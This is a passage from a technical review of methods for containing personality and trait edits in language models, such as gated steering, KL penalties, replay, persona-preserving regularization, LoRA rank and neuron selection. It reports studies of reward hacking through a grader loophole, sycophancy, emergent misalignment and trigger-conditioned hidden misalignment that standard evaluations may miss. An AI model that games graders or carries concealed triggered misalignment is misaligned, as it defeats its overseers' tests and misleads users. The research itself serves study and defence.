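1. Sample a steering vector from a collection built around concepts such as crime or anger, and give it a random strength, positive or negative.
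2. Steer the model with it on ordinary requests, and train the model to minimise the KL divergence between its steered output and the original model's unsteered output.
3. Leave the vector out of one batch in eight, so that the model still works normally without steering.
4. After training, steer only the requests that a classifier flags as suspicious.

Stickland and colleagues found that steering still worked on jailbreak prompts after this training, so the model had not learned to ignore steering altogether. They attribute this to the training data, which contained ordinary questions and answers and nothing resembling a jailbreak. In effect, the trained weights act as a soft gate that lets steering affect some inputs more than others.

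The paper measures answer quality in Llama-2-7B with MT-Bench, a set of 80 conversational questions that GPT-4 scores out of 10. Steering at a moderate strength lowered the original model's score from 6.53 to 6.05, and the trained model's from 6.63 to 6.43. Jailbreaks succeeded 19.3% of the time against the steered original model and 17.7% against the steered trained model, compared with about 20% for either model without steering. The paper's main result, 44% fewer successful jailbreaks, also required a separate round of safety fine-tuning, which accounted for most of the reduction.

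Their classifiers can be used to test the gating formula. A simple probe on the model's activations flagged 20% of the MT-Bench questions. When only flagged questions were steered, 21% of the original model's quality loss remained, as did 20% of the trained model's, almost exactly as the formula predicts. The formula fits the target effect less well. The probe flagged 67% of the harmful requests, but the trained model kept only about 30% of its reduction in jailbreaks. These reductions are only a few points, so noise may explain the gap. The probe may also have missed the requests on which steering helped most, which would violate the formula's assumption.

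The training carried over to a vector for reducing sycophancy, which is the result most relevant to traits. At the same steering strength, the trained model picked the answer suggested by the user 35% of the time, compared with 41% for the original model, and picked the correct answer 41% of the time, compared with 37%. Its MT-Bench score barely fell, from 6.63 to 6.61.

Most later methods, including conditional activation steering, dynamic scaling and GAPS, still flag inputs but leave the model's weights unchanged. A version of dynamic scaling by Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues is the closest to the earlier method. It trains the gate and the steering together and penalizes changes to activations on ordinary text. Without the penalty, the gate learned to turn steering on for almost everything. The jointly trained version with the penalty did better than the simpler one in Gemma-2-2B,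 but not in the two Qwen models. KL-divergence penalties remain more common in fine-tuning, where they keep a model close to a frozen copy of itself.

### Which traits suit a gate

Gating suits traits that a developer wants only in recognisable situations, such as gentleness with upset users or playfulness in creative writing. It also avoids one route by which OpenAI's goblins spread, because steering leaves the weights unchanged. A gated trait cannot spread to other contexts unless steered answers end up in later training data.

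Role-playing systems also choose among several traits. In *Facet-Level Persona Control by Trait-Activated Routing with Contrastive SAE for Role-Playing LLMs*, Tang, Wan and colleagues (2026) have the model pick which of 30 personality vectors each question calls for, so that a request for writing advice brings in openness but not extraversion. Combined with a prompt describing the character, this reproduced all five broad traits for 23 of 26 characters in Qwen3-4B, compared with 8 for the prompt alone. The main comparison varied the vectors and the prompt but not how the vectors were chosen, so it does not show how much that choice contributed. Feng and colleagues' system predicts a coefficient between −2 and 2 for each Big Five trait at every turn and sets any below 0.5 in absolute value to zero.

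A gate on the input cannot help with a trait that should hold everywhere. If the aim is less flattery in every conversation, there are no inputs to spare, and the edit has no effect whenever the gate stays off. A floor on the trait's level can spare answers that already show enough of the trait. But a developer who wants more of the trait than the model normally shows has to set the floor above the model's usual level, so nearly every answer gets steered.

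A gate also does not affect which other traits change once steering is on. Jin and colleagues found that security and self-direction, which oppose each other in the theory of values they used, have similar directions in Llama-2-7B. Steering towards security may therefore also strengthen self-direction on the questions where the gate fires. The cleaning methods described earlier are meant to reduce this overlap.

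The studies above that compared gated with ungated steering measured toxicity, refusal, general knowledge or fluency, but not other personality traits in the steered answers. A developer has to measure those separately, on steered conversations only. In the example of the upset users, candour falls by 0.4 points in every steered conversation, but the average loss over all 10,000 conversations is only 0.03 points, which is easy to overlook.

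## Holding other behaviour in place with retain data and a reference model

Unlike gated steering, fine-tuning changes weights that the model uses on every input. To contain the edit, a developer can also train the model to preserve its other behaviour. One way is to mix in retain data, which are examples of behaviour that should stay the same. Another is to penalise the model for drifting from a reference model, a frozen copy made before the edit.

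### The KL penalty term by term

The penalised loss is usually:

loss = task loss + *λ* × KL(*p*₀ ‖ *p*)

The task loss is the ordinary fine-tuning loss, the average of −log(probability) over the tokens of the example answers.

For the second term, the developer runs both models on text where behaviour should stay the same. At each position, the frozen model gives probabilities *p*₀ for the next token, and the model in training gives probabilities *p*. The divergence at that position is the sum of *p*₀ log(*p*₀/*p*) over all tokens. If the frozen model gives "yes" 70% and "no" 30%, and the trained model gives each 50%, the divergence is 0.7 × log(0.7/0.5) + 0.3 × log(0.3/0.5), or about 0.08.

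*InstructReplay* (Shi, Kou and Zhou, 2026) derives how the penalty acts. The penalty's gradient on each token's score is *p* − *p*₀, so here it pushes "yes" up and "no" down with a strength of 0.2 each. The penalty is zero at the start of training, when the two models are identical. It then grows roughly with the square of the change, so it restrains small changes weakly and large ones strongly. It acts directly only at the protected positions, and affects other text only because the same weights process it.

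The weight *λ* sets how strongly training penalises drift. Elcock, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment*, varied it while fine-tuning two 3-billion-parameter models on maths and programming. They made 112 comparisons with the original models, covering behaviours such as refusal, sycophancy and power-seeking. The average change was 4.68 percentage points without a penalty, 4.26 with a weight of 0.05, 3.80 with 0.1 and 2.29 with 0.5.

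The penalty measures distance from the frozen model, so it reverses improvements along with damage. In the wider experiment without a penalty, 28 of 60 changes were improvements and 30 were for the worse. A developer who wants other traits left alone has to accept losing the improvements too.

Too large a weight hinders the edit. When Shi and colleagues raised *λ* from 0.25 to 4 in one model, the model forgot slightly less but learned a quarter fewer new facts. The best values in the studies below range from 0.05 to a million, probably because each study scales its losses differently, so developers have to tune the weight for their own setup.

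### Forward and reverse KL

KL divergence depends on the order of the two distributions. The formula above is forward KL, which weights each token by the frozen model's probability. Reverse KL, the sum of *p* log(*p*/*p*₀), weights it by the trained model's. Suppose the frozen model opens its answers in style A 50% of the time, style B 49% and style C 1%:

| Change during training | New shares of A, B and C | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
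|---|---|---|---|
| The model nearly stops using B | 98%, 1%, 1% | 1.57 | 0.62 |
| The model takes up C | 25%, 24.5%, 50.5% | 0.65 | 1.64 |

Forward KL is large when the new model stops doing something the old model often did, and reverse KL is large when it starts doing something the old model rarely did. *Drift-Constrained Optimization* (2026) therefore recommends the forward form for ordinary fine-tuning, where the main worry is lost abilities, and the reverse form for reinforcement learning.

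A trait edit can remove wanted behaviour or add unwanted behaviour. A model made more cheerful might stop giving warnings, which forward KL would penalise heavily, or start mentioning goblins, which reverse KL would penalise heavily.

The two forms also use different text. Forward KL can use answers the frozen model generated once, before training. Reverse KL needs new samples from the model being trained, which takes more compute but exposes any new habit as soon as it appears.

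### Which text to protect

In experiments by Shi and colleagues, the choice of protected text mattered more than the form of the penalty. They taught three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters new facts, using short question-and-answer pairs from technical documents or biomedical articles. The main side effect was a change in response style. On a test of instruction-following, the median answer shrank from 190 words to 20, and one model answered a request for a letter to a friend with a single eight-word sentence.

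They then applied the same forward KL penalty, at the same weight, to different text. The figures are percentage points, averaged over six combinations of model and subject:

| Text the penalty covers | Loss on instruction-following | Average loss on five general benchmarks | Gain on the new facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.9 | 28.1 | 15.2 |
| The answers in the training data | 43.3 | 20.6 | 14.0 |
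| Text the model wrote with no prompt | 14.2 | 9.2 | 15.6 |
| The model's own answers to general instructions | 2.6 | 2.4 | 15.5 |

The penalty on the training answers covered only about a tenth as many tokens as the other penalties, which may partly explain its poor result. The last two rows used the same number of tokens, so they can be compared directly. Unprompted text is outside the chat format people use, and holding it steady only partly protects chat behaviour.

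Developers choose protected text to represent the behaviour they want to keep. The general instructions in this study covered maths, code and instruction-following, which the benchmarks also test, but Shi and colleagues did not check abilities the protected text left out, such as safety behaviour. For a trait edit, the protected text should include situations where the likely spillover would show, such as a user asking for blunt criticism when the edit makes the model warmer.

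### Replaying the model's own answers

Rollout replay is a simpler alternative to the penalty. The frozen model answers a set of prompts once, and the developer adds the answers to the training data as ordinary examples. Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, show why this works. If the frozen model wrote the text, then, averaged over its possible texts:

KL(*p*₀ ‖ *p*) = average of log *p*₀(text) − average of log *p*(text)

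The first average does not depend on the model in training, so minimising the divergence is the same as minimising the second part, which is the ordinary loss on that text. Replay treats each sampled word as the only right answer, while the KL penalty uses the probabilities of all possible words, so replay has the same gradient on average but is noisier.

In the experiment on new facts, scores on the general benchmarks fell 3.1 points with replay and 2.4 points with the KL penalty on the same answers. Replay, however, does not require running the frozen model during training.

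The equivalence fails when the model did not write the text itself. Shi and colleagues replaced the model's answers with those from the instruction dataset, and the loss rose to 7.5 points. In one of the three models, accuracy on general knowledge fell by 18.2 points for one subject and 12.3 for the other. Marek and colleagues saw something similar when they taught a small Llama model a hardware description language. Ordinary training on text resembling its original training data made the model forget more than it did with no protection, while a KL penalty on the same text almost eliminated forgetting.

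Ordinary training on retain data from another author teaches the model to write like that author. This is a small edit in itself, and it matters for personality because much of personality is expressed through writing style. A KL penalty on the same data only penalizes changes from the model's earlier predictions.

Neither method helps if the model has no spare capacity. Marek and colleagues trained a tiny model on 17,000 tokens of English per parameter, which nearly saturated it, and it could then learn Spanish only by losing English. A model trained on 20 tokens per parameter improved its Spanish without losing English.

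### The persona hierarchy model

The question of where to apply protection also arises with system prompts. *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, by Zhao, Wu and colleagues, asks why a habit trained under one prompt sometimes stays there and sometimes spreads, as OpenAI's goblins did. It proposes that a model has a default persona, shown when there is no system prompt, that influences its behaviour under every other prompt. Training under a prompt that elicits something close to the default would then change the model's behaviour under all prompts.

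A small experiment motivated the idea. Qwen3-4B was trained, with no system prompt, to accept harmful requests, and it accepted all of them. A system prompt demanding refusal lowered its acceptance rate to 26.2%, compared with 0% for the untrained model. A malicious prompt raised the untrained model's acceptance rate only to 76.1%.

For the main test, they fine-tuned 120 models, one for each combination of two base models, four behaviours and 15 system prompts. The behaviours were mentioning goblins, reasoning briefly, praising a user's wrong answer, and passing the visible tests of a coding task without solving it (reward hacking). The narrowness of a trained habit is:

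narrowness = rate under the training prompt − average rate under the other prompts

Before any fine-tuning, they also measured how far each prompt moved the model's activations from their default. For a band of middle layers, they averaged the activations over 10,000 web texts under each prompt, then took the cosine distance from the average without a system prompt.

Habits trained under more distant prompts were narrower. The correlation, averaged over the four behaviours, was 0.72 in Qwen3-4B and 0.59 in Llama-3.1-8B, which leaves about half or more of the variation unexplained. Zhao and colleagues advise using distance only to rank prompts, since it does not predict how far a given habit will spread.

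They also tried to locate the habit inside the network by replacing the trained model's activations with the untrained model's at particular tokens. Replacing them at the system prompt removed more of a narrow habit. For a broad habit, the tokens that open the assistant's turn mattered more, and these are the same under every prompt.

Two further experiments deliberately changed the distance. In one, the researchers first trained a behaviour with no system prompt and then trained under another prompt. When both stages taught goblin mentions, narrowness fell from 63.5 points to 4.8. This is weak evidence, because the first stage alone had already made goblins common under the other prompts (46.4%). The result across behaviours is more persuasive. After goblin training, sycophancy trained under other prompts had a narrowness of 7.4 points instead of 20.7.

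In the other experiment, they trained the model to answer web texts under a playful-mentor prompt exactly as it would with no prompt. This reduced the distance from the default from 0.0221 to 0.0014. Reward hacking taught afterwards under the mentor prompt then spread completely (narrowness fell from 18.5 to −0.1), while goblin mentions stayed fairly narrow (from 61.9 to 51.3). As a control, they aligned two unrelated personas with each other. This hardly changed the distance from the default, but the narrowness of sycophancy still fell from 26.0 to 16.9, so that distance cannot be the only cause.

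Both experiments suggest a risk for developers who train in stages. An edit that a distant prompt would have contained may spread if earlier training has moved that prompt closer to the default.

### Persona-preserving regularization

If habits spread through the default persona, a developer can try to hold that persona still while training the habit elsewhere. Zhao and colleagues call this persona-preserving regularization. The task loss uses the examples under the training prompt, and a forward KL penalty uses the same kind of user requests with no system prompt:

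loss = task loss(training prompt) + KL(*p*₀ ‖ *p*)(no system prompt)

They tested it under "You are a helpful assistant", a prompt from which habits spread easily. The figures below are how often each habit appeared under that prompt and, on average, under other prompts, such as a noir detective or a merchant:

| Model and habit | No protection | KL penalty | Replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, goblins, training prompt | 56.0% | 61.0% | 62.7% |
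| Qwen3-4B, goblins, other prompts | 39.4% | 4.5% | 4.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, hacking, training prompt | 69.0% | 74.2% | 85.1% |
| Qwen3-4B, hacking, other prompts | 69.5% | 10.7% | 9.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, goblins, training prompt | 60.1% | 64.0% | 64.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, goblins, other prompts | 50.5% | 6.1% | 5.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, hacking, training prompt | 87.9% | 86.7% | 86.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, hacking, other prompts | 87.1% | 24.5% | 25.0% |

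The penalty contained spillover unusually well. The target effect survived or grew in every case, and the penalty reduced the habit under prompts it had not covered. However, reward hacking in Llama still appeared in a quarter of answers.

The measure covers spillover from one context to another, but not changes in other traits under the training prompt. A model trained to mention goblins under that prompt might also have become less careful under it, and the penalty would do little to stop this because it applies only without a system prompt.

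The same method makes hidden bad behaviour easier to build. Zhao and colleagues trained Llama on risky financial advice with one of four triggers in the system prompt, such as a random code or a date. Adding the penalty cut misalignment without the trigger from 28–49% to below 5%, but misalignment with the trigger stayed at about 60%. Such a model would show little misalignment on standard questions. *Conditional misalignment* found that further training on harmless data can hide misalignment in the same way. An evaluation of a contained edit therefore has to include the training context.

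### Reinforcement learning with the same penalty

In reinforcement learning the method behaved differently. Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on programming problems with a grader that had a loophole: a solution earned full reward if it defined its own test function and that function ran without an error. They trained under a prompt describing an expert programmer, and used reverse KL to hold the model steady when it had no system prompt. The accuracy figures here are averages of their results under four prompts:

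| Training | Accuracy | Reward hacking, range over the four prompts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39.5% | 0% |
| Reinforcement learning | 44.0% | 41.8% to 54.7% |
| With a KL penalty under the training prompt | 40.3% | 0% |
| With a KL penalty under no system prompt | 44.2% | 0% to 0.2% |

Both penalties stopped the hacking, but the one applied under the training prompt also removed most of the accuracy gain. That gain is only about 5 points, and results under a single prompt varied by up to 6 points between runs, so the accuracy figures are much less certain than the hacking figures.

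Hacking vanished even under the training prompt, where the new penalty did not apply. In the fine-tuning experiments, habits under the training prompt survived. Zhao and colleagues suggest that this is because fine-tuning shows the model the habit directly, whereas reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour the model happens to produce. A penalty that makes an exploit rarer everywhere therefore leaves few attempts to reward.

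Suppressing the hacking helped here because nobody wanted it. If a developer used rewards to teach a new style under one prompt, the penalty might suppress that style too, but the study did not test this.

### Why penalising the trained context fights the edit

A short calculation shows the conflict. Suppose the examples always use a certain word at some point in an answer, and the frozen model gives that word a probability of *q*. The task loss pushes the probability towards 1 and a forward KL penalty at the same point pushes it back towards *q*. The two pushes balance at:

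*p* = (1 + *λq*) / (1 + *λ*)

If the reference model gives the trained behaviour a probability *q* of 1% and the penalty applies in the training context, the trained model can reach about 80% with a penalty weight of 0.25, 50.5% with a weight of 1, and 21% with a weight of 4. More training does not raise these probabilities, because they minimise the penalised loss. When the penalty covers other contexts, the model can in principle satisfy both the training loss and the penalty completely, as long as it can distinguish the contexts. In *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025) found that computing the penalty on the training data itself prevented broad misalignment but, as expected, also blocked the narrow behaviour.

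In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) found that the KL divergence from the original model, measured on the new task, predicts how much a model forgets elsewhere. It explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in a toy image-recognition problem and 71% in language models. This might suggest penalising that divergence during training on the new task.

But their comparison is among models that solve a task in different ways. Many correct solutions to a maths problem resemble what the model would have written anyway, and a training method that finds those solutions disturbs other behaviour less. A trait edit has fewer such options because its purpose is to change the model's answers. The finding is still useful for choosing examples, because among answers that show the trait equally well, those closest to the model's own style should cause less spillover.

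Relaxing the penalty during training can also reduce the conflict. Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models*, studied student models that pick up a teacher model's traits from seemingly unrelated data, such as a fondness for dragons from solutions to maths problems. They penalised drift on the training answers at full strength for the first of three epochs (passes through the data), then lowered the weight steadily to zero, so that by the end the penalty no longer limited what the model could learn.

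Averaged over five models, the probability of naming the teacher's favourite animal rose by 0.85 percentage points instead of 3.32, and accuracy on the maths problems rose by 22.2 points instead of 23.0. The loss in maths accuracy varied between models, and one Llama model lost 7.3 points of its gain. Penalising only the last epoch worked less well than penalising only the first. However, Yanagisawa and colleagues averaged the trait over the whole of training, which favours any method that suppresses it early, so the final models may differ less than these figures suggest.

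### Penalties on activations

A developer can also hold the model's internal activations steady instead of its output. The broad version, LDIFS, adds the squared distance between the trained and frozen models' activations to the training loss. Kaczér and colleagues computed this distance at every fifth layer. Like output KL, LDIFS resists wanted changes as well as unwanted ones.

Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, penalise only chosen features. They start from a model that has already become broadly misaligned through fine-tuning, and use a sparse autoencoder to find the features that changed most. They keep those that cause misalignment when added to the original model and reduce it when subtracted from the misaligned one, which left 20 features in Llama-3.1-8B. If *z* is a feature's activation in the model being trained and *z*₀ its activation in the frozen model, the penalty for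 a feature that rises with misalignment is:

max(0, *z* − *z*₀)²

For features that fall with misalignment, the sign is reversed. The penalty is zero unless the feature moves the wrong way, so the rest of the edit can proceed.

They trained on six kinds of bad advice or insecure code, using features found only from financial advice. At one setting of the weight, broad misalignment fell by 93% on average, incoherent answers rose by 2.7 percentage points, and performance on the narrow task fell by about 4% in relative terms. This was a better trade-off than an ordinary KL penalty. But the KL method they cite computes the penalty on the training data, which is probably a weak baseline, given the calculation above.

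The protection faded over several epochs of training, and misalignment returned even at high penalty weights. Freezing all the layers after the penalised one did not prevent this, and a new search found other features at the same layer that could produce misalignment. Adding those to the list kept misalignment lower. Training can get around a penalty on a fixed list of features, and building the list requires knowing the unwanted trait in advance.

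### Narrow and general solutions

The strongest evidence about how long a contained edit lasts comes from Soligo, Turner and colleagues, in *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*. They tried to make a model give bad medical advice but otherwise behave normally. After ordinary fine-tuning on 6,000 examples, the model gave bad answers to about 60% of medical questions and misaligned answers to about 40% of general ones.

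Mixing in good advice on other subjects did not teach the model to give bad medical advice without also making it broadly misaligned. The model still became broadly misaligned when bad medical advice made up a sixth of the data. Broad misalignment reached zero only when the bad advice was diluted to a twelfth, and by then the model gave bad medical advice less than 5% of the time.

A KL penalty made it possible to train models to give bad medical advice without making them generally misaligned. For each medical example, GPT-4o wrote a parallel one on another subject, such as finance, with a good answer and a bad one. The penalty kept the model close to its original predictions on a mixture of both. The resulting models gave bad medical advice up to 65% of the time and no misaligned answers to the general questions. Including the bad answers probably helped, because general misalignment would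 make harmful advice on subjects like finance more likely, and the penalty directly discouraged that change.

Soligo, Turner and colleagues compared the narrow solution with the general one in three forms: a single trained steering vector, a rank-1 LoRA and a rank-32 LoRA. The narrow solution was harder to maintain.

- The general solution fitted the medical examples better, and did so with smaller changes to the model.
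- Random noise added to the trained parameters damaged the narrow solution faster.
- When they removed the penalty and went on training, both the steering vector and the LoRA models returned to general misalignment.

Oddly, a model that gives bad advice about everything fits the medical examples better than one that gives only bad medical advice. In the discussion below the post, one of the researchers suggested that this may be because a narrow model has to recognise medical questions and incurs a large loss whenever it fails. For example, a generally misaligned model that always gives the expected word a probability of 50% has an average loss of 0.69, while a narrow model that gives it 60% in 95 cases out of 100 and 0.01% in the other five has an average loss of 0.95. Another commenter objected that models can easily tell when a question is medical, so such failures should be rare. The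 researcher described the explanation as untested.

The model returned to general misalignment while training continued on the bad medical advice, so a developer should keep the penalty on for as long as the trait examples are in the training data. This result does not show that any later fine-tuning would undo a contained edit. The change also happened in reverse when the penalty was added to a model that was already generally misaligned, which eventually produced the narrow solution.

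A weak penalty can make an edit look contained when it isn't. At low penalty weights, some models gave no misaligned answers to the general questions, but became broadly misaligned when Soligo, Turner and colleagues scaled up the trained parameters. These models had learned the general direction, at a strength just below the level at which it showed. At higher penalty weights, scaling up did not bring out the misalignment. The same check is easy to run on any contained edit, by multiplying the trained change by two or three and testing whether the spillover reappears.

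## Limiting which weights and neurons an edit may change

A developer can freeze most of the model and let the edit change only a small part of it, hoping that fewer trainable weights leave less room for unintended change. Penalties leave every weight free to change and discourage unwanted results. Projections that protect chosen inputs, and methods that remove a trait's subspace from activations or gradients, limit the direction of the change. In experiments so far, the number of trainable weights has predicted spillover poorly. Their position in the network has mattered more, though not for every trait.

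### What a low rank limits

LoRA's formula usually includes a scaling factor:

*W′* = *W* + (*α*/*r*)*BA*

Here *r* is the rank and *α* is a constant the developer sets (unrelated to the steering coefficient). *A* has *r* rows and *B* has *r* columns. The adapter takes the inner product of its input with each row of *A*, then adds the columns of *B*, each weighted by the matching inner product. The rank therefore limits how many input directions the adapter can respond to and how many output directions it can change.

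*Mechanistic Insights into LoRA* (2026) counts the parameters trained in Qwen2.5-1.5B when adapters are placed on three of the attention matrices in each layer. Rank-1 adapters in one layer would train 6,656 parameters, and the count grows in proportion to the rank and the number of layers. Rank 32 in all 28 layers trains 5.96 million parameters, compared with about 88 million entries in the full matrices. Rank 32 in only 8 layers trains 1.70 million.

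These restrictions don't limit the size of the change, because *B* and *A* can grow and the scaling factor multiplies their product. One common rank-1 recipe sets *α* to 512.

A rank-1 adapter adds a single fixed vector, scaled by a number that depends on the input. If the adapter is applied to the matrix through which an MLP writes to the residual stream, it acts as a steering vector with a learned strength. Since many traits correspond roughly to one direction, rank 1 can be enough to strengthen a trait in every context.

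### Rank-1 adapters and emergent misalignment

Turner and colleagues (2025) produced emergent misalignment by training a single rank-1 adapter on one layer. *Correct, Don't Delete* (Epifano, 2026) applied their recipe to Qwen2.5-14B, with the adapter in layer 24 of 48. The adapter has about 19,000 trainable parameters, compared with about 14 billion in the model. Half of the 13,698 training examples were bad medical advice and half were ordinary chat. After training, the model gave misaligned answers to 28.5% of general questions, with a range of 27.6% to 29.6% across three training runs.

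The same recipe barely taught the model to cheat on tasks with a flawed grader, raising its cheating score by 17.1 points on a 100-point scale. Epifano then switched to rank 32, which raised the score by 42.6 points on a larger set of tasks. A low rank can thus hinder a model from learning a narrow skill while still letting it learn a broad trait, the opposite of what containment requires.

In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) also produced broad misalignment with a single rank-1 adapter, using risky financial advice. They warn that such results depend on surface features of the data. Training on safe advice seemed to repair the model within 40 examples, but most of this rapid repair disappeared when the safe answers were about as long as the risky ones.

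In one experiment, lower ranks caused more spillover than higher ones. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on insecure code at four ranks and asked it the eight standard questions:

| LoRA rank | Misaligned, share of all answers | Misaligned, share of prose answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.4% | 15.8% |
| 8 | 7.4% | 10.9% |
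| 32 | 5.1% | 6.6% |
| 64 | 1.3% | 3.1% |

Full fine-tuning on the same data gave about 0.3%. Drake and Eberstadt suggest that a low-rank adapter has too little capacity to learn insecure coding as a separate skill, so training strengthens a misaligned persona already in the model that happens to help with the task. A larger update can represent the skill separately. Consistent with this, low-rank training moved the activations towards the persona direction, while full fine-tuning moved them slightly away from it.

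The higher ranks caused a different side effect, in which the model increasingly replied in code to questions that had nothing to do with code. As the rank rose from 1 to 64, the share of answers written in prose fell from about 80% to 12%. Drake and Eberstadt treat this as part of the narrow skill, but a developer would probably count it as spillover. Their plain-text prompt format may have made it worse. When they fully fine-tuned a related coding model, 26% of its answers were in prose with that format, compared with 72% with the normal chat format.

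Raising the rank is not a reliable fix either. In the 7B and 14B versions of the model, misalignment stayed at or below about 2% at every rank. When the 32B model was fully fine-tuned on bad medical advice instead of insecure code, 22% of its answers were misaligned. Extra capacity may help only in large models and with training data whose harm is not obvious from the text.

### Restricting training to three layers

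In *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, Carnegie Mellon researchers separated how strongly a model learns a trait from how far the trait spreads at a given strength. A single spillover rate combines the two. The researchers trained five models of 7 to 14 billion parameters to give unsafe advice about medicine or extreme sports, then measured how often each model gave unsafe advice on the training topic and on others, such as cooking and home repair. By varying the learning rate and other settings, they produced many versions of each model that had learned the trait to different degrees.

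They converted each rate to its position on a bell curve, the probit scale, on which 16% becomes −1, 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes 1. On this scale, the results for each pair of topics fell close to a straight line:

position on the other topic = intercept + slope × position on the training topic

When training updated all the layers, most settings only moved a model along the line. Weaker training reduced spillover only by weakening the trait too. LoRA rank had little effect on the slope. For Qwen2.5-14B trained on medical advice, ranks from 1 to 256 gave slopes within 0.13 of full fine-tuning on all five other topics. Weight decay, which discourages large weights, also changed the slope by at most 0.13.

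Updating only three consecutive layers did change the slope, which was generally lower when the updated layers were deeper in the model. For medical training and home-repair questions, pooled over the five models, it was 0.63 for the first three layers and 0.37 for the last three. Suppose two models, one with its first three layers updated and the other with its last three, both give unsafe advice on 50% of medical questions and 16% of home-repair questions. If further training raises the medical rate to 84%, the home-repair rate rises to about 36% in the first model and 26% in the second.

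The last three layers had the lower slope in all ten pairs of topics and in 48 of 50 comparisons within single models. Updating only the first three layers sometimes spread the trait more than updating the whole network:

| Model and topics | First three layers | All layers | Last three layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3-7B, medicine to extreme sports | 1.15 | 0.82 | 0.69 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, medicine to cybersecurity | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.60 |

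A slope does not determine the intercept, so the researchers also compared models directly. They paired models trained on the first three layers with models trained on the last three, matching their rates on the training topic to within two percentage points. Across 1,450 comparisons on other topics, the median advantage of the last layers was only 2 points, but many of those models had barely learned the trait. Where both models showed it on at least half of the training-topic questions, the median advantage was 28 points, and the last layers did better in 94% of 376 comparisons. The test is fair because it holds the target effect nearly equal, although about three quarters of all the comparisons come from one model, Qwen2.5-14B.

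The method failed to contain sycophancy. Whichever layers the researchers trained, a model that learned to flatter users about legal questions flattered them about as often on finance, security and sports. The researchers suggest that sycophancy spreads so easily that every topic behaves like the training topic. This is discouraging for personality edits, because the traits developers usually adjust are more like flattery than dangerous medical advice.

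Training only the late layers also limits useful generalization. When the researchers trained Qwen2.5-14B this way to answer questions about Wikipedia passages, improvements carried over less to other kinds of text and other languages. A developer who wants a trait to appear everywhere would therefore lose some of the intended change. The experiments tracked one trait across topics, so they do not show whether late-layer training protects a model's other traits.

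The reason for the depth effect is unknown. Steering did not reproduce it, since adding an unsafe direction worked best at the middle layers and the slope showed no consistent trend with depth. The result therefore helps in choosing which weights to train, but gives no reason to steer at the last layers.

### Finding personality neurons

An edit can change less than a whole layer. Each neuron in an MLP computes one number, its activation, and adds a fixed vector scaled by that number to the residual stream. Llama-3-8B has 14,336 of these neurons per layer. If a few of them were responsible for a trait, a developer could change only those.

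Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *DPN-LE*, look for these neurons by contrasting opposite ends of a Big Five trait:

1. Take 1,000 questions per trait. Put each one to the model with a description of a high-trait person, and again with a description of a low-trait person.
2. Record every MLP neuron's activation at the last token of the prompt, and subtract the low-trait average from the high-trait average.
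3. Divide each difference by the neuron's typical variation within the two groups. This gives Cohen's *d*, a measure of how reliably the neuron separates them. Keep neurons where *d* is above 0.8 or below −0.8.
4. Of these, keep only neurons whose raw difference is among the largest 0.5% in its layer.
5. While the model writes, add a multiple of the raw difference to each selected neuron, or subtract it to lower the trait.

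In Llama-3-8B, this method selects about 72 neurons in each of layers 12 to 31. The model's weights do not change. The method selects about 700 neurons for each end of a trait, while an earlier method, NPTI, selected about 21,000.

GPT-4o scored the steered answers from 1 to 10 for the trait and for fluency. At the best strength for each trait, DPN-LE averaged 9.11 for the trait and 9.08 for fluency, while NPTI scored 9.43 and 9.86. Zheng and colleagues ran the knowledge and reasoning tests at a lower strength, 0.8. The table gives the scores at that strength, including a variant that pushes the most reliable neurons harder. The losses are in percentage points, averaged over the five traits, from starting accuracies of 75.4% on school maths problems and 66.4% on trivia:

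| Measure | NPTI | DPN-LE | DPN-LE, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trait score | 9.43 | 8.02 | 7.84 |
| Fluency | 9.86 | 9.85 | 9.89 |
| Maths loss, raising a trait | 16.0 | 10.3 | 7.1 |
| Maths loss, lowering a trait | 40.8 | 5.1 | 5.9 |
| Trivia loss, raising a trait | 5.1 | 6.2 | 4.0 |
| Trivia loss, lowering a trait | 6.5 | 8.2 | 5.9 |

The comparison favours DPN-LE because its edit was weaker. An unedited Qwen2.5-7B scores about 6 on each trait. If Llama starts at a similar level, DPN-LE moved the traits by about 2.0 points and NPTI by 3.4. When raising traits, DPN-LE did roughly 60% as much damage to maths as NPTI, which might be expected from an edit about 60% as strong. When lowering traits, it did far less damage than that, so the selection of neurons probably helped there.

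Prompting remains a strong alternative to changing neurons. Prompting with a personality description written by ChatGPT scored 9.35 for the trait and 9.90 for fluency, though Zheng and colleagues did not report its effect on maths.

### Neurons that serve more than one purpose

Zheng and colleagues argue that the damage occurs because many neurons are involved in both personality and general knowledge. Part of their evidence is a plot in which activations for high-trait and low-trait prompts form separate clusters with some overlap, but this is weak support because the plot includes no test of knowledge. The trivia results are more persuasive. Unweighted DPN-LE changed about 30 times fewer neurons than NPTI and moved the traits less, yet lost more trivia accuracy.

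The selection procedure does little to avoid shared neurons. The two groups of neurons have *d* of opposite sign, so each neuron belongs to only one end of a trait, but it may still serve other traits or arithmetic. The reliability test is also easy to pass. In layer 12 of Llama, 21% to 41% of neurons pass it, depending on the trait. The shares for the five traits add up to 144%, so at least 11% of the neurons pass for two or more traits. Nearly all the narrowing comes from keeping only the neurons with the largest differences.

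At a fixed strength of 1.0, raising the share of neurons selected from 0.5% to 3% left the trait score almost unchanged (8.59 and 8.68) but lowered fluency from 9.33 to 7.78. Selecting only 0.1% gave higher fluency (9.90) but a lower trait score (7.55).

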